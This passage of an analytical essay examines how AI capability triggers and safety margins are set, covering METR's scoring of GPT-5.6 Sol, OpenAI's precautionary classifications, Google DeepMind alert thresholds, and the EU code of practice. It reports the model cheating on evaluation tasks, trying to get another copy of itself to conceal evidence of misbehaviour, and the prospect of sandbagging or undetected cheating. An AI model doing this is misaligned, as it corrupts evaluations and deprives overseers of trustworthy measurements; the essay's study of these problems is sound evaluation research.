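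METR's estimate of the 50 percent time horizon depends on how it scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the first interval is 8 times its bottom, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Even the middle estimate of 71 hours is outside the first interval. On the logarithmic scale, one standard error around 11.3 hours is a factor of about 1.7, so 270 hours is five or six standard errors higher, depending on how one adjusts for the interval's asymmetry.

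The first interval does not include this difference because METR uses the same scoring rule each time it resamples the tasks and attempts. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks and on luck, assuming it is right to count cheating as failure. Using four times as many tasks would roughly halve the standard error on the logarithmic scale but would not bring the three estimates closer together.

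The difference is also large compared with the rate of progress. If horizons double every 89 days, they take about 13 months to grow 24-fold but only about 68 days to grow by one standard error. Under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached a trigger lowered by one standard error only if the original trigger was about 19 hours or less. If the developer had discarded the cheating attempts, the model would have reached any trigger up to 71 hours, even if the trigger had not been lowered.

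None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts can also bias the result, because models don't cheat on a random selection of tasks. If the model cheated mostly when it could not solve a task, the remaining attempts would make it look too capable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that discarding attempts also throws away data from some of the most informative tasks. METR had no data left for several long tasks.

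The right choice depends partly on what the trigger is for. Finding a hidden answer is not evidence that a model can do a long software project. But if the trigger concerns hacking, exploiting a flaw in the test environment is evidence of the ability the developer is worried about, and counting that attempt as a failure would hide that ability.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Using other evidence is sensible when a test fails, but a trend is least helpful for a model that departs from it, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which made the model.

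OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post under a nondisclosure agreement. METR says the review did not change the post's conclusions or tone, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

A lower cheating rate would not necessarily make the next result more accurate. METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so new instructions might account for part of any drop. A model might also cheat in ways harder to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI caught and reported such incidents. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It says testing before release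 cannot settle this question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### How OpenAI classifies a model when it is unsure

OpenAI allows for doubt by classifying a model as dangerous before it has proof. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it treated as High in cyber capability at launch. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either. It applied the safeguards anyway because it could not rule out High capability after the model passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests.

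OpenAI says that excelling on all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so treating a model as High once it passes them is cautious. But requiring all three passes makes the rule less cautious, because one score that is too low can keep a dangerous model below the threshold. If a model with High capability had a 90 percent chance of passing each test, and the errors were independent, it would fail at least one test 27 percent of the time. OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group also look at other evidence, which may catch some of these models.

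Random error can still matter near such thresholds. OpenAI had kept the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it did not operate consistently enough. On the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, that model scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each. If OpenAI tested both models this way and all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. Chance could explain the gap on this test, although the classification also depended on the other two tests.

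OpenAI used the same reasoning in August when it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. After gathering more evidence, it concluded on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, a Critical model can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

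OpenAI made the precautionary announcement 25 days before the final classification, and later evidence supported the announcement. This is only one case, and OpenAI made both judgments itself, so it does not show how often developers that cannot rule out a capability later find that the model has it.

The phrase "cannot rule out" lowers the effective trigger, since doubt is enough to bring in safeguards. OpenAI sets the margin by deciding how much evidence it needs to rule something out, but gives no number for it. METR could not rule out a time horizon of more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol based on its time-horizon test, yet it concluded from other evidence that the model was probably not exceptional. Two careful people could both apply the phrase to that model and disagree about whether to restrict it.

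### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets an earlier warning instead. Version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also uses alert thresholds, which a model is meant to reach before it reaches one of these levels. The thresholds can be based on test results, expert assessments and other information. Google DeepMind calls the gap between threshold and level a safety buffer. It sets the size of the buffer itself and gives no number.

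The buffer is mainly an allowance for progress between full assessments, because an alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next one. A standard error would usually be too small for this. If assessments are six months apart and time horizons double every 89 days, time horizons will grow about fourfold between assessments, so the alert would have to be set at about a quarter of the critical level. In the Opus 4.5 example, lowering a trigger by one standard error reduced it by less than a third.

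An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. But if Google DeepMind decides that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. The change may be justified, because an alert that goes off too early is a poor warning. But it also lets the company move the threshold after seeing the score, as Alabama did with its teacher examinations. Unlike Alabama, Google DeepMind would be changing the point at which it investigates, and the critical level would stay the same.

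An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. One improvement it mentions is a set of Tracked Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) says it has added in certain domains, in a post updated in April. These levels cover significant risks that may appear below the critical levels and bring proportionate safeguards, so less depends on whether the company puts one threshold in exactly the right place.

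### The European safety margin

The European code also lets each developer set its own safety margin and gives no number. But the margin has to allow for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been, so it explicitly covers systematic error, unlike a licensing rule based on the SEM.

The code also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when a developer wants to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one and do less testing. This margin must allow for measurement errors and for missing information about the older model. Widening it makes it harder for the new model to qualify, so this margin, like the code's general one, favors caution.

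The code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires developers to tell the AI Office what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for accepting the risk. Their reports must describe how they elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples could help the AI Office notice a broken task or a model that often refuses, but five are too few to detect rare cheating.

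The AI Office needs enough qualified people to use these reports. When the European Commission published the code in 2025, the independent experts who led its drafting supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

Competition can instead push developers toward release. Google DeepMind's framework treats weak safeguards on similarly capable rival models as a reason that releasing its own may add little risk. Some developers' frameworks also have clauses about going ahead when competitors deploy potentially unsafe systems. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told the code's signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A developer could set a wide margin for its tests and still lose much of the protection it gives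 by relying on such a clause.

### What a developer could take from licensing

The GMC's fixed, published rule for PLAB 2 is easier to check than any of these margins. AI developers could similarly publish their triggers and margins before they test a model.

They would also have to publish the scoring rules. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon changed by a factor of at least 24 depending on how cheating was scored, so a developer that could choose the scoring afterwards would have little need to move the trigger to get the result it wanted. METR avoided this problem by reporting its standard result alongside the alternatives. Counting refusals as successes, as OpenAI does, would be a useful rule to fix in advance because it limits the developer's discretion and errs on the side of caution.

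Licensing is much less helpful for deciding how large the margin should be, because boards have no general measure of systematic error either. California lowered the pass mark for its disrupted bar examination by subtracting SEMs, but the SEM does not estimate how many points candidates lost because of the disruption.

A developer can estimate some of these errors separately. It can score every refusal as a success to find the most that refusals could have lowered the result. It can do the same with cheating, although an estimate of more than 270 hours is too unreliable to justify a permanent restriction and would instead be a good reason to run more tests before release. For weak elicitation, the developer can retest older models with its latest methods and record how much their scores rise. If their time horizons typically increased by half, a trigger at two-thirds of the dangerous level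 would allow for a similar error in the next model. The real error may be larger, because retesting only reveals abilities that the latest methods can elicit.

Sandbagging is harder to measure. The European code lists further training as one way to draw out a model's abilities. A large jump in the score after a little training would suggest that the model had been holding back, but the developer could not rule this out if the score hardly moved. Licensing boards have little experience with this because their candidates want to pass.
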